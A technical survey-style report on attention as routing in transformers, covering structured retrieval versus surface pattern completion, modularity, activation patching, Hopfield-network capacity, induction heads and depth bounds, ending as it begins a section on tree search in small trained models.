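# Modular routing and structured retrieval in attention-based neural networks: evidence and tests

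## Attention as routing, and the two explanations to be told apart

Attention is an operation in neural networks in which the vector at one position in an input gathers information from the vectors at other positions, in proportions that the network computes separately for each input. It is the central component of the transformer, an architecture that most large language models now use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Graph neural networks perform similar operations on data made up of nodes and links, such as molecules or citation records.

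In an attention-based network, the trained weights stay fixed while the flow of information changes with the input. *Routing* is the usual word for how the input determines which positions or components pass information to which others. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists "adaptive routing" among the advantages of attention.

Suppose a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and answers "Ann". It may have retrieved the name using an internal record that Ann and pie belong together, or it may have followed a surface pattern in the text, such as Ann being the name mentioned most recently. Both explanations fit this answer, but they predict different results for other inputs and for experiments that alter the network's internal activity. A separate question is whether the mechanism behind the answer is made up of modules, meaning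 parts that each do one job and are reused wherever that job recurs.

### One lookup in numbers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. An attention head is the unit that performs the lookup. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

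$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total.

In the original model, each query and key has 64 entries. If a query's dot products with three keys are 32, 8 and 0, dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head would return about 10.8, whereas an ordinary computer lookup would return exactly 10.

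The gap between 10 and 10.8 depends on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 8, 2 and 0 would put 99.7% of the weight on the first item and return about 10.03, while three equal scores would return the plain average, 20. The same formula can therefore retrieve almost exactly one item or average over the whole text, and training determines where a given head falls in that range. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from spreading out as vectors get longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without the division, long vectors would push the softmax to extremes where learning stalls.

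The attention formula contains no information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines to each token's input vector. A head can use an address such as "the second clause" only if the network can work out order from some source. Models that generate text also apply a mask that sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, and hence their weights to zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

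### Where a head attends and what it carries

A transformer layer contains several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original model). Their outputs reach later layers through the *residual stream*, a vector kept at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to it without interfering with each other's output.

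Elhage and colleagues also rewrote the attention formula to separate two things that the standard notation runs together. If x holds the residual stream at all positions, a head computes

$$h(x)=(A\otimes W_OW_V)\,x,\qquad A=\text{softmax}(x^{T}W_Q^{T}W_Kx)$$

Scaling is omitted here. The matrix A mixes information across positions, and the *query-key circuit*, $W_Q^{T}W_K$, governs where the head attends. The *output-value circuit*, $W_OW_V$, acts on each position's vector separately and determines what the head reads there and how it writes the result elsewhere. To see that the two circuits are independent, one can run a model once, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the second run's output scores are a linear function of the tokens.

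Those models had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, which process each position separately and hold more of a standard transformer's parameters than attention does. The division into "where" and "what" holds for any single head, but it explains much less of a full-sized model.

### Attention as message passing

A graph neural network keeps a vector at every node and updates it by *message passing*. It forms a message from each neighbour, combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, and computes the node's new vector from the old one and the combined message. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, showed that attention fits this template. Treat each token as a node and link every token to every other. The message from token j to token i is then j's value multiplied by the attention weight:

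$$h_i^{\text{new}}=\phi\left(h_i,\ \sum_{j}w_{ij}\,W_Vh_j\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the softmax weight from the formula above, and φ stands for the rest of the layer: the addition to the residual stream, a normalisation and the feed-forward network. The softmax denominator sums over all tokens, so a message between two of them depends a little on all the others. In a text-generating model, the mask removes half the links, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

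Restricting the sum to a node's neighbours gives a graph attention network. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) computed scores only between linked nodes, and between each node and itself. They noted that letting every node attend to every other drops all structural information. One of their test sets, the citation network Cora, has 2,708 documents and 5,429 links. Unrestricted attention on it requires about 7.3 million scores per head, compared with roughly 13,600 under the restriction. Their network also computed each score with a small learned layer, whereas the transformer uses a dot product.

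Intermediate designs exist. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares four designs: fixed weights over neighbours, learned weights over neighbours, learned weights over all nodes with a bonus for nearby ones, and learned weights over all nodes without a bonus. The same code can run all four with a change of mask or bias. The choice of design affects how to interpret orderly information flow, because the designer of a graph attention network supplies part of the order in advance, whereas a language model has to learn nearly all of it. The equivalence itself does not show what the trained weights do in either case.

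### Structured retrieval and surface completion

*Structured retrieval* here means fetching an item by a role, an address or a binding that can change independently of the item. A *binding* is the internal link that records which items belong together, such as Ann and pie. The name Ann stays the same if it moves to another clause, or if Ann comes to love jam instead. *Surface pattern completion* means producing the continuation favoured by token identity, co-occurrence, recency or frequency, without using such a role, address or binding.

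The original sentence is consistent with both explanations, but small changes to it can distinguish them. The table below compares retrieval by binding with two simple surface rules. One rule gives the last name in the passage, and the other gives the name that is more common in training text. We assume that Ann is more common than Pete and that John is more common than Ione.

| Text before "Who loves pie?" | Retrieval by binding | Last name | Commoner name |
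|---|---|---|---|
| Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Names exchanged: Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie. | Pete | Pete | Ann |
| Order exchanged: Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. | Ann | Pete | Ann |
| Frequencies changed: John loves jam, Ione loves pie. | Ione | Ione | John |

A model that answers all four rows correctly follows neither surface rule. It could still follow a third, "give the name just before the food", which also gets every row right. The prompt "Jam pleases Pete, pie pleases Ann. Who likes pie?" would expose that rule, because it gives Pete when the correct answer is Ann. Behavioural tests of this kind exclude only the shortcuts the experimenter thought of, which is one reason researchers also intervene inside the network.

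Sharp, input-dependent attention does not prove structured retrieval, because a head can route information between positions and still be completing text from token statistics. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without feed-forward networks amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus a set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a certain next token. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep … in mind", and do the same for "keep … at bay". The query-key circuit links "in" or "at" to "keep", and the output-value circuit links "keep" to "mind" or "bay". Because neither circuit uses all three words at once, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this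 type in their models.

Other heads in the same one-layer models are harder to place. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model were copying, that is, raising the probability of a token that had already appeared in the text. The copied token came from the passage at hand, which looks like retrieval, but the heads copied it only to places where word-pair statistics already made it plausible. (With a second layer, transformers can form induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.)

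It seems best to treat structured retrieval and surface completion as the ends of a range, because several mechanisms can add to the probability a model gives each possible next token. A common name might gain a few percentage points over a rare one even where a binding determines the answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, the source of the example of Ann and the pie, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that language models also mix kinds of retrieval, combining an address based on position with two other routes to the same name.

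Neuroscientists use "pattern completion" in a nearly opposite sense, for a form of retrieval. In *Pattern separation and pattern completion*, a paper on human memory, it means that a partial cue reactivates the representation of a complete event, as when a place brings back both the person one met there and the objects in the scene. Researchers attribute the process in part to CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose cells connect back onto one another. A review, *A process analysis of the CA3 subregion of the hippocampus*, cites an experiment in which mice that lacked a certain receptor in CA3 had trouble finding their way through a familiar water maze after the experimenters removed some of the usual landmarks. In this report, "surface completion" always has the meaning given above.

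### Specialisation, separability and reuse

Researchers who call a network modular may be making any of three claims. *Specialisation* means that different functions engage different parts. *Separability* means that one can disable either of two functions and leave the other intact. *Reuse* means that the network uses the same part each time it performs a given function. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

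Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, report a case in which units were specialised for particular tasks, but disabling those units did not separate the tasks. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the network with the tanh activation function, 30% of the units were specialised for one of the two tasks. Disabling those units did so much damage beyond their own task that the score for double dissociation (harming each task while sparing the other) was 0.00. They then looked for separable directions in the joint activity of all units. Rotating the coordinates raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation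 raised it to 0.47. Networks with the softplus activation function scored 0.59 even at the level of single units.

So a network may have separable functions that a list of specialised neurons would not reveal. This is particularly relevant to transformers, because Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything. Saha and colleagues report similar subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models, but their main test was whether sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning lie close together in the relevant subspace. We give this test less weight than the recurrent-network result because it does not disable anything.

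Reuse is the most demanding property. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A network that reused its modules would send both pairs through one adder. After training, they froze the weights and removed those needed for the first sum. In a feed-forward network, accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum but stayed at 94% on the second. In a recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%. The networks had learned two separable adders instead of reusing one for both sums.

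Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing data to a shared module, such as an adder, is simple in principle but harder in a standard network, because the same weights must both move the data and transform them. Attention gives a transformer dedicated machinery for moving data, but when they tested transformers on SCAN, a set of text commands designed to measure systematic generalisation, they still found weights that served only particular combinations of commands.

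A more direct test of reuse is to extract parts of a network and recombine them. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports rebuilding a composite rule from parts of a single trained network without retraining, but only where the output of one part suited the input of the next. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) cautions that building a network from separate blocks does not guarantee that the blocks will have meaningful functional roles.

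Modularity and structured retrieval are also independent of each other. A single, widely reused head might only favour recent names, and a model might look up every binding correctly while using separate weights for foods, cities and colours.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

Most of the causal evidence comes from two tools. The first, *ablation*, removes or neutralises a component, typically by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Either way, ablation removes everything the component carried. If a model can no longer complete "The Colosseum is in", the ablated component may have carried the landmark, the language of the prompt,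 or the fact that a place name should follow.

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark. Everything the two prompts share stays constant, so the result concerns only their difference.

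Putting an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original tests whether the original activation is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one works, but corrupting only one has no visible effect. Redundant "backup" heads in real transformers behave in this second way, so a component can be important and still appear unnecessary.

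Researchers use both tools to find *circuits*, in the general sense of subgraphs of components and connections that recover most of a model's performance on a task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such results show only that the intervention changed a chosen measure on the tested prompts. Claiming that a circuit is the mechanism needs further evidence.

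In the example of Ann and the pie, an interchange can test what the table above could not. The experimenter runs a model on "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?", saves the residual stream at the last token in some middle layer, and inserts it into a run on "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The correct answer to both prompts is Ann. If the saved vector carries the address "first clause", the patched model should answer Pete. If it carries the word "pie" or a pointer to Ann, the answer should stay the same. The answer would also stay the same if that layer held nothing relevant, so only a switch to Pete would be informative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using longer lists, in which each candidate mechanism predicts a different word.

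## What theory says attention can store and retrieve

Interventions test what one trained network does, while theorists study which lookups attention can perform at all and how large a network must be to perform them.

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory. It stores a set of patterns, and when it starts from a damaged or partial pattern it moves, update by update, towards the stored pattern most like it. The classical version has binary units, and d of them hold only about 0.138d random patterns, with small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version with continuous values and the update rule

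$$\xi^{\text{new}}=X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$$

The columns of X are the stored patterns and ξ is the network's current state. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the softmax favours the best match. The rule is the attention formula, with ξ as the query, the stored patterns as the keys and β equal to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$.

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out that attention matches Hopfield retrieval exactly only for a single head with identity projections. A Hopfield network compares the state with stored patterns and returns a mixture of those same patterns, so it finds an item by how closely the state resembles it. An ordinary attention head compares keys but returns values, and the two can hold different information. The key can therefore serve as a label that does not resemble the item it retrieves, which is what structured retrieval requires. The equivalence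 does not determine what these labels contain.

Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if it has its own surrounding region, overlapping no other, from which every starting point converges to a single nearby state. For random patterns in d dimensions, they proved that with probability 1 − p the network can store at least

$$N\ge\sqrt{p}\;c^{\,(d-1)/4}$$

patterns, where c depends on β, on the length of the patterns and, weakly, on d and p. The growth is exponential, but it starts low. In one of their settings (β = 1, d = 20, p = 0.001, patterns of length $3\sqrt{d-1}$), c is about 3.15 and the formula guarantees only 7 patterns. With 60 dimensions and the other settings unchanged, it guarantees more than 500,000.

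One condition is that the patterns get longer as d grows, which spreads their dot products apart. Attention instead divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so training would have to lengthen the queries and keys to compensate. Another condition is that the patterns are random, whereas the vectors for related words tend to be similar. Retrieval of any one pattern depends on its *separation* Δ, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with another pattern. The bound on the retrieval error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\beta\Delta}$.

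### From a clean lookup to a blend

This example uses three stored patterns of length 1: A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (−1, 0). A and B are similar, so each has a separation of 0.2, while C has a separation of 1.8. The query is exactly A, so its dot products with the three patterns are 1, 0.8 and −1. The table shows one update at three values of β.

| β | Weights on A, B, C | Vector returned |
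|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | (1.00, 0.01) |
| 2 | 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 | (0.90, 0.24) |
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | (0.34, 0.21) |

At β = 20 the network retrieves A almost perfectly. At β = 2 it returns a blend of A and B, and repeating the update brings their weights closer together, to about 0.49 each. Ramsauer and colleagues call this kind of mixture a *metastable state*. C can still be retrieved at β = 2, since a query equal to C puts 96% of the weight on it. At β = 0.1 even C is not separated enough to be retrieved, and the result is close to the average of all three patterns, (0.27, 0.20).

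Blending items is a problem when similar keys lead to different answers, but not when the items carry the same value, as two mentions of one person might. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* describes alternatives to the softmax that retrieve a stored pattern exactly and keep the exponential capacity. Ramsauer and colleagues found that in trained transformers, heads in the first layers mostly average over everything and heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets, so retrieving a single item is only one of the things attention heads do.

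### Building an induction head from two layers

Given "red 7 blue 4 red", an induction head should produce "7", the token that followed the earlier "red". A head that matches only tokens resembling "red" will attend to the earlier "red" instead of the "7" after it. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained models solve this by passing the output of one head into the keys of another.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream. The position of "7" now holds its own identity and the label "after red". The position of "4" holds the label "after blue".
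2. In the second layer, the final "red" produces a query for the label "after red". The keys come from the label subspace, so the best match is at "7".
3. The second head's output-value circuit reads the token's own identity at that position and raises the probability of "7".

If the matching label scores 6 and the other four positions score 0, the second head puts 99% of its weight on "7". If the match scores only 1, that weight falls to 40% and the head returns a blend, as in the Hopfield example. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, with no feed-forward network. In that construction, the first layer needs only relative position and the second needs only similarity. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. An earlier construction for such heads used three layers.

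By this report's definition, an induction head performs structured retrieval. Swapping "7" and "4" in the text makes it return "4", because the label depends on the neighbouring token and not on the item. But the label records only adjacency. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", an induction head at the final "pie" would copy the full stop that followed the first "pie", so retrieving "Ann" requires a different address.

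### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer transformer, each key depends only on its token and position, so the key at "7" cannot record that "red" came before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this observation into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using a puzzle in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice may send Bob a single message, after which he must name the bit. Since she does not know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least k bits.

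Alice's bits can be placed in a text where they alternate with markers chosen by Bob. Every marker is 0 except the one just before the bit he needs, which is "?", and the text ends with another "?". An induction head at the end would return exactly that bit. In a one-layer transformer, Bob's markers do not affect what each of Alice's bits contributes to the final position. She can add up her contributions in advance and send Bob the totals, and he can add his own to get the answer. The totals take up roughly h × m × p bits, for h heads, width m and p bits of numerical precision. If the transformer is always right, that product must grow in proportion to k, and so to the length of the text.

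Two layers are enough with a constant number of heads and a constant width, provided the precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Doubling the text therefore adds only a constant number of bits to the precision, whereas it doubles the size that a single layer needs.

Extra width or precision can let a single layer solve this task, but not longer chains of lookups. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that one attention-only layer with k heads cannot perform k + 1 successive induction steps, even with unlimited width and precision. They derive this from a result on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Multiplying out the softmax denominators shows that the layer's decision depends on the sign of a sum of products, each involving at most k input bits. The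 parity of k + 1 bits depends on all of them, so no such sum can have the right sign for every input, but the task becomes possible with one more head.

### Depth for chains of lookups

In the string "c d b c a b a", one induction step from the final "a" gives "b", a second gives "c", and a third gives "d". A network that took one step per layer would need another layer for every extra step. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that k steps need only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with one head per layer and constant width. After two layers, every position holds the result of its own single step. The third layer can follow that result to a position that has also completed a step, making two steps in total, and each further layer doubles the number, so sixteen steps take six layers.

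They also trained transformers with two to six layers on tasks of up to 16 steps. Six layers handled all 16 steps, five handled 8 and four handled 4, as the construction predicts. Their proof that much shallower transformers can't do the task depends on an unproven conjecture about how many rounds of communication a group of computers needs to tell one large cycle from two smaller ones.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for Transformers with several layers that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. In their task, each step combines the previous result with a new part of a query at the end of the text. The doubling trick fails here because the mask hides the query from earlier positions, so they cannot compute steps in advance. For L steps, a model with L + 1 layers needs a size that grows only as a power of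 log n, where n is the length of the text, while a model with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of n.

For two layers, however, the theorem rules out only models in which heads × width × precision is at most $n^{1/256}$, which is about 1.06 for a text of a million tokens. It shows that depth matters as texts grow without limit, but it excludes no practical model. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that a similar bound for ordinary chains of facts, such as the birthplace of someone's teacher, appears to remain open.

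Written intermediate steps can replace depth. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can solve their task if it writes each partial result into the text before computing the next.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) find the same jump between one layer and two for graph search in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. The input lists links as pairs of nodes, and the network must name a node that the current node links to. On a dense graph with N nodes, one layer needs a size proportional to N², measured as heads × width × precision. Two layers need only about N log N for a full depth-first search, which follows links until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. The first of these two layers copies each link's source onto its target, as a previous-token head does. With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) links, or nine links with six layers.

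### Width and memory for many pairs

An induction head has to tell apart all the labels in a text. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can return the value for any one of N keys with a width proportional to log N. This fits the Hopfield result, because if capacity grows exponentially with width, the necessary width grows as the logarithm of the number of items.

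*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can do several lookups in one text. For example, a model reads "A 4 B 3 C 6" and is then asked for the values of C, A and B. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions mix positions using filters that stay the same for every input and so cannot adapt to the varying distance between a question and its answer. These models reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the text.

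The difference also appears in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues studied word pairs that recurred within a passage but were uncommon in the training data, so frequency alone poorly predicted the second word. These cases made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between attention and gated convolutions. An attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a convolutional model with 1.4 billion on these cases.

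This ability requires memory that grows with the input, because attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention removes the softmax and compresses the past into a matrix of fixed size. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) gives the maximum capacity of such a head as $d_h$ pairs, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in a key. Some methods fall well short of this maximum. With 24 pairs and 32 entries per key, the paper's own method recalled every pair, while DeltaNet, an existing method, scored 0.010. In the experiments of *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a gated linear model needed a larger state as the number of pairs rose, whereas softmax attention averaged at least 99.9% accuracy in every setting.

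Storing pairings in the weights takes more parameters than retrieving pairings from the text. For example, a head might need to attend from any country to its capital. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) calculated that the total key dimension (the number of heads times the entries per key) must grow roughly as the number of such pairings divided by the width of the model. The number of query-key weights therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairings. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) reports that Nichani and colleagues found similar scaling for facts that a one-layer transformer stores. The rule "match the same token" should need far fewer weights than a list of arbitrary pairings, because one projection can serve every token.

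Adler also found that many small heads store more pairings than a few large ones with the same total key dimension, even when each item has only one target. Spreading the pairings over more heads reduces interference between them. Having many heads is therefore weak evidence of modularity, since a network may need them for storage even if they do not have separate functions.

### Whether training finds these mechanisms

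The constructions prove that suitable weights exist and give the resources they require, but they don't prove that training will find those weights. The lower bounds hold for any training method, but only for networks that are correct on every possible input. A one-layer model can still predict ordinary text well from skip-trigrams and fail on the rare cases that the proofs rely on.

Even when a network can represent a solution, training may not find it easily. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on induction tasks that trained only the input and output embeddings and kept the attention weights frozen. The best solution was hard to find with attention alone, and much easier with residual connections and layer normalisation added. A network may also learn a cruder solution first. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed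 to the predictions early in training, possibly through skip-trigrams, but stopped once induction heads had formed.

Ma and Sojoudi give one of the few proofs that also cover learning. They show that a two-layer transformer trained with an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent learns to perform depth-first search, and that the trained model works on graphs it has not seen. The proof requires a curated set of examples that treats all node labels alike, so no label is more common than another and a rule based on frequency does not help. Ordinary text does not meet this condition, because some names and words are far more common than others.

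## Small transformers trained on tasks with known solutions

To see which mechanisms transformers learn, researchers train small ones on artificial tasks for which they can write down a correct procedure. They then compare that procedure with the one the network learned.

### Following variables through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. Each program has 16 assignments and a query. In a shortened version, the assignments might be k = 2, d = 7, j = k, e = d and w = j, with a query for the value of w. The answer is 2, which takes three steps to reach, from w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The lines about d and e are distractors. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9% of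 unseen ones correctly.

The model learned in three stages. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and accuracy stayed near 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model had started to give the number on the first line or, in some programs, the second. These rules often work, since the sampling procedure tends to put the starting value of a long chain near the top. In the example above, the first-line rule gives the right answer, but it would give 7 if the first two lines were swapped. Accuracy began to rise again around step 14,000 and reached 99%. Five more runs from different random starting weights went through the same stages.

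To trace how the value reached the answer, Wu and colleagues ran interchange interventions between each program and a copy with a different number at the start of the chain. In most programs, the value moved along the chain from the right-hand side of one line to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9, and then to the end of the program. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had at least two steps, the value instead moved directly to the final token, and did so in the earliest layers. The model still used the first-line rule after training, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism overrides it only when necessary.

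The same division appeared on unfamiliar programs. The model had trained on chains of at most four steps, but it remained accurate on chains of up to 13 when the answer came after the first two lines. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The traced route only partly explains the 13-step result, because the interchange signal weakened or disappeared in the later steps of four-step chains.

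The best evidence for structured retrieval comes from swapping parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Exchanging only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and exchanging only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The address (the name) and the item (the number) can therefore change independently, as structured retrieval requires. One head in layer 8 served both the second and third steps of a chain, which is some evidence of reuse. But other heads handled the first step, so the model did not use a single lookup module for every step.

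### Applying a function by position

In Wu's programs, the address is a variable name. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a model that uses position as the address in *Circuit explained*. A prompt assigns colours to symbols, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and gives an example of a function S: B S D = pink blue pink. The model must then evaluate A S B. In the example, S returned the colour of the symbol on its right, then its left, then its right again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

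The model has two encoder layers to read the prompt and two decoder layers to write the answer, with eight attention heads per layer. It answered 94% of 2,000 unseen prompts correctly. Tang and colleagues traced the following steps:

1. In the example, the output colour "pink" attends to D and picks up D's place in "B S D", which is third.
2. In the question, B is third. One head copies this place onto B in the list of colours, and another passes it from B to "blue".
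3. The decoder attends to the first colour in the example's output, "pink", and picks up the label "third". It uses that label as a query, finds "blue", which carries the same label, and writes "blue". It then goes on to the example's next colour.

To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the positions that A and B passed on, while keeping the decoder's queries fixed. As predicted, the main output head moved its attention from the correct colour to the other one. Randomly shuffling the positions did not cause this shift. Accuracy on the whole task fell only to 76%, because other heads do similar work. Removing any single head also made little difference. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence about the main output head but weaker evidence about the whole model.

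Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, could not identify the function at any position. Tang and colleagues conclude that the circuit moves tokens around without encoding what the function means. The network could still encode the function in a more complicated way that linear probes miss, but this would add little because the example in the prompt already shows everything the function does.

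The same types of head also appeared in another model, which had three encoder and three decoder layers and handled functions of up to five arguments. However, the original model performed at chance when the input was written "S A B" instead of "A S B", so its circuit works for new symbols only if the function symbol stays in second place.

### How data diversity decides between memorising and generalising

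Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, asked how the variety of the training data affects which mechanism forms. They used Markov chains, in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. They drew K such tables over ten states, generated sequences from them and trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next state.

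A network can predict the next state well in two ways. It can count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence, which also works for tables it has never seen. Or it can identify which of the K tables produced the sequence and recall that table from its weights, which needs a shorter sequence but fails on new tables.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each method. Counting relies on an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. For recall, the second attention layer spreads its attention widely and averages information about neighbouring pairs into one summary vector. A feed-forward network then combines this vector with the current state to make a prediction. When they inserted the summary vector from a sequence produced by one table into a run on a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first table. Recall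 therefore also involves a lookup here, with the items stored in the weights and a summary of the whole sequence serving as the address.

The outcome depends on two boundaries:

| Number of tables, K | What the trained network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises the tables |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises first, then memorises with further training |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalises and continues to do so |

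The boundary at K = 94 arises because the induction circuit and the memorising circuit compete during training. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form whatever K is, while memorising gets slower as K grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output and receives larger updates, which slows the other's development. Among 64 runs with K = 94, some formed the induction circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

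Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each solution. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by providing the identity of the table in use raised it tenfold. Neither change altered the induction circuit's task, so the results fit a race between the two solutions better than a fixed limit on what the network can represent.

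They attribute the boundary at 7,000 to limited capacity, but the evidence for this is less direct. The figure is extrapolated from the growing delay between generalising and memorising, and another method gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the boundary rose roughly exponentially with the size of the summary vector, up to about 100 entries. Removing one hidden layer from the network that decodes the vector cut the boundary by a factor of ten.

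The same experiments help explain why induction heads appear suddenly. Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model governed mainly by two quantities, the strength of attention to the previous token (δ) and the strength of the match in the second layer (β). Each does little to reduce the error without the other, so training increases both only slowly at first. Small statistical biases push both upwards until the softmax sharpens and the error drops abruptly.

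One of these biases is that, averaged over many chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left. This makes attention to the previous token slightly useful even without a match. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by resampling the second-to-last token, δ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted. The correlation had therefore helped the mechanism form, although the finished mechanism does not use it.

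### Searching trees and larger graphs

Search requires repeated lookups and a choice between branches. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's links, then a goal and the root, and the model writes the path from root to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

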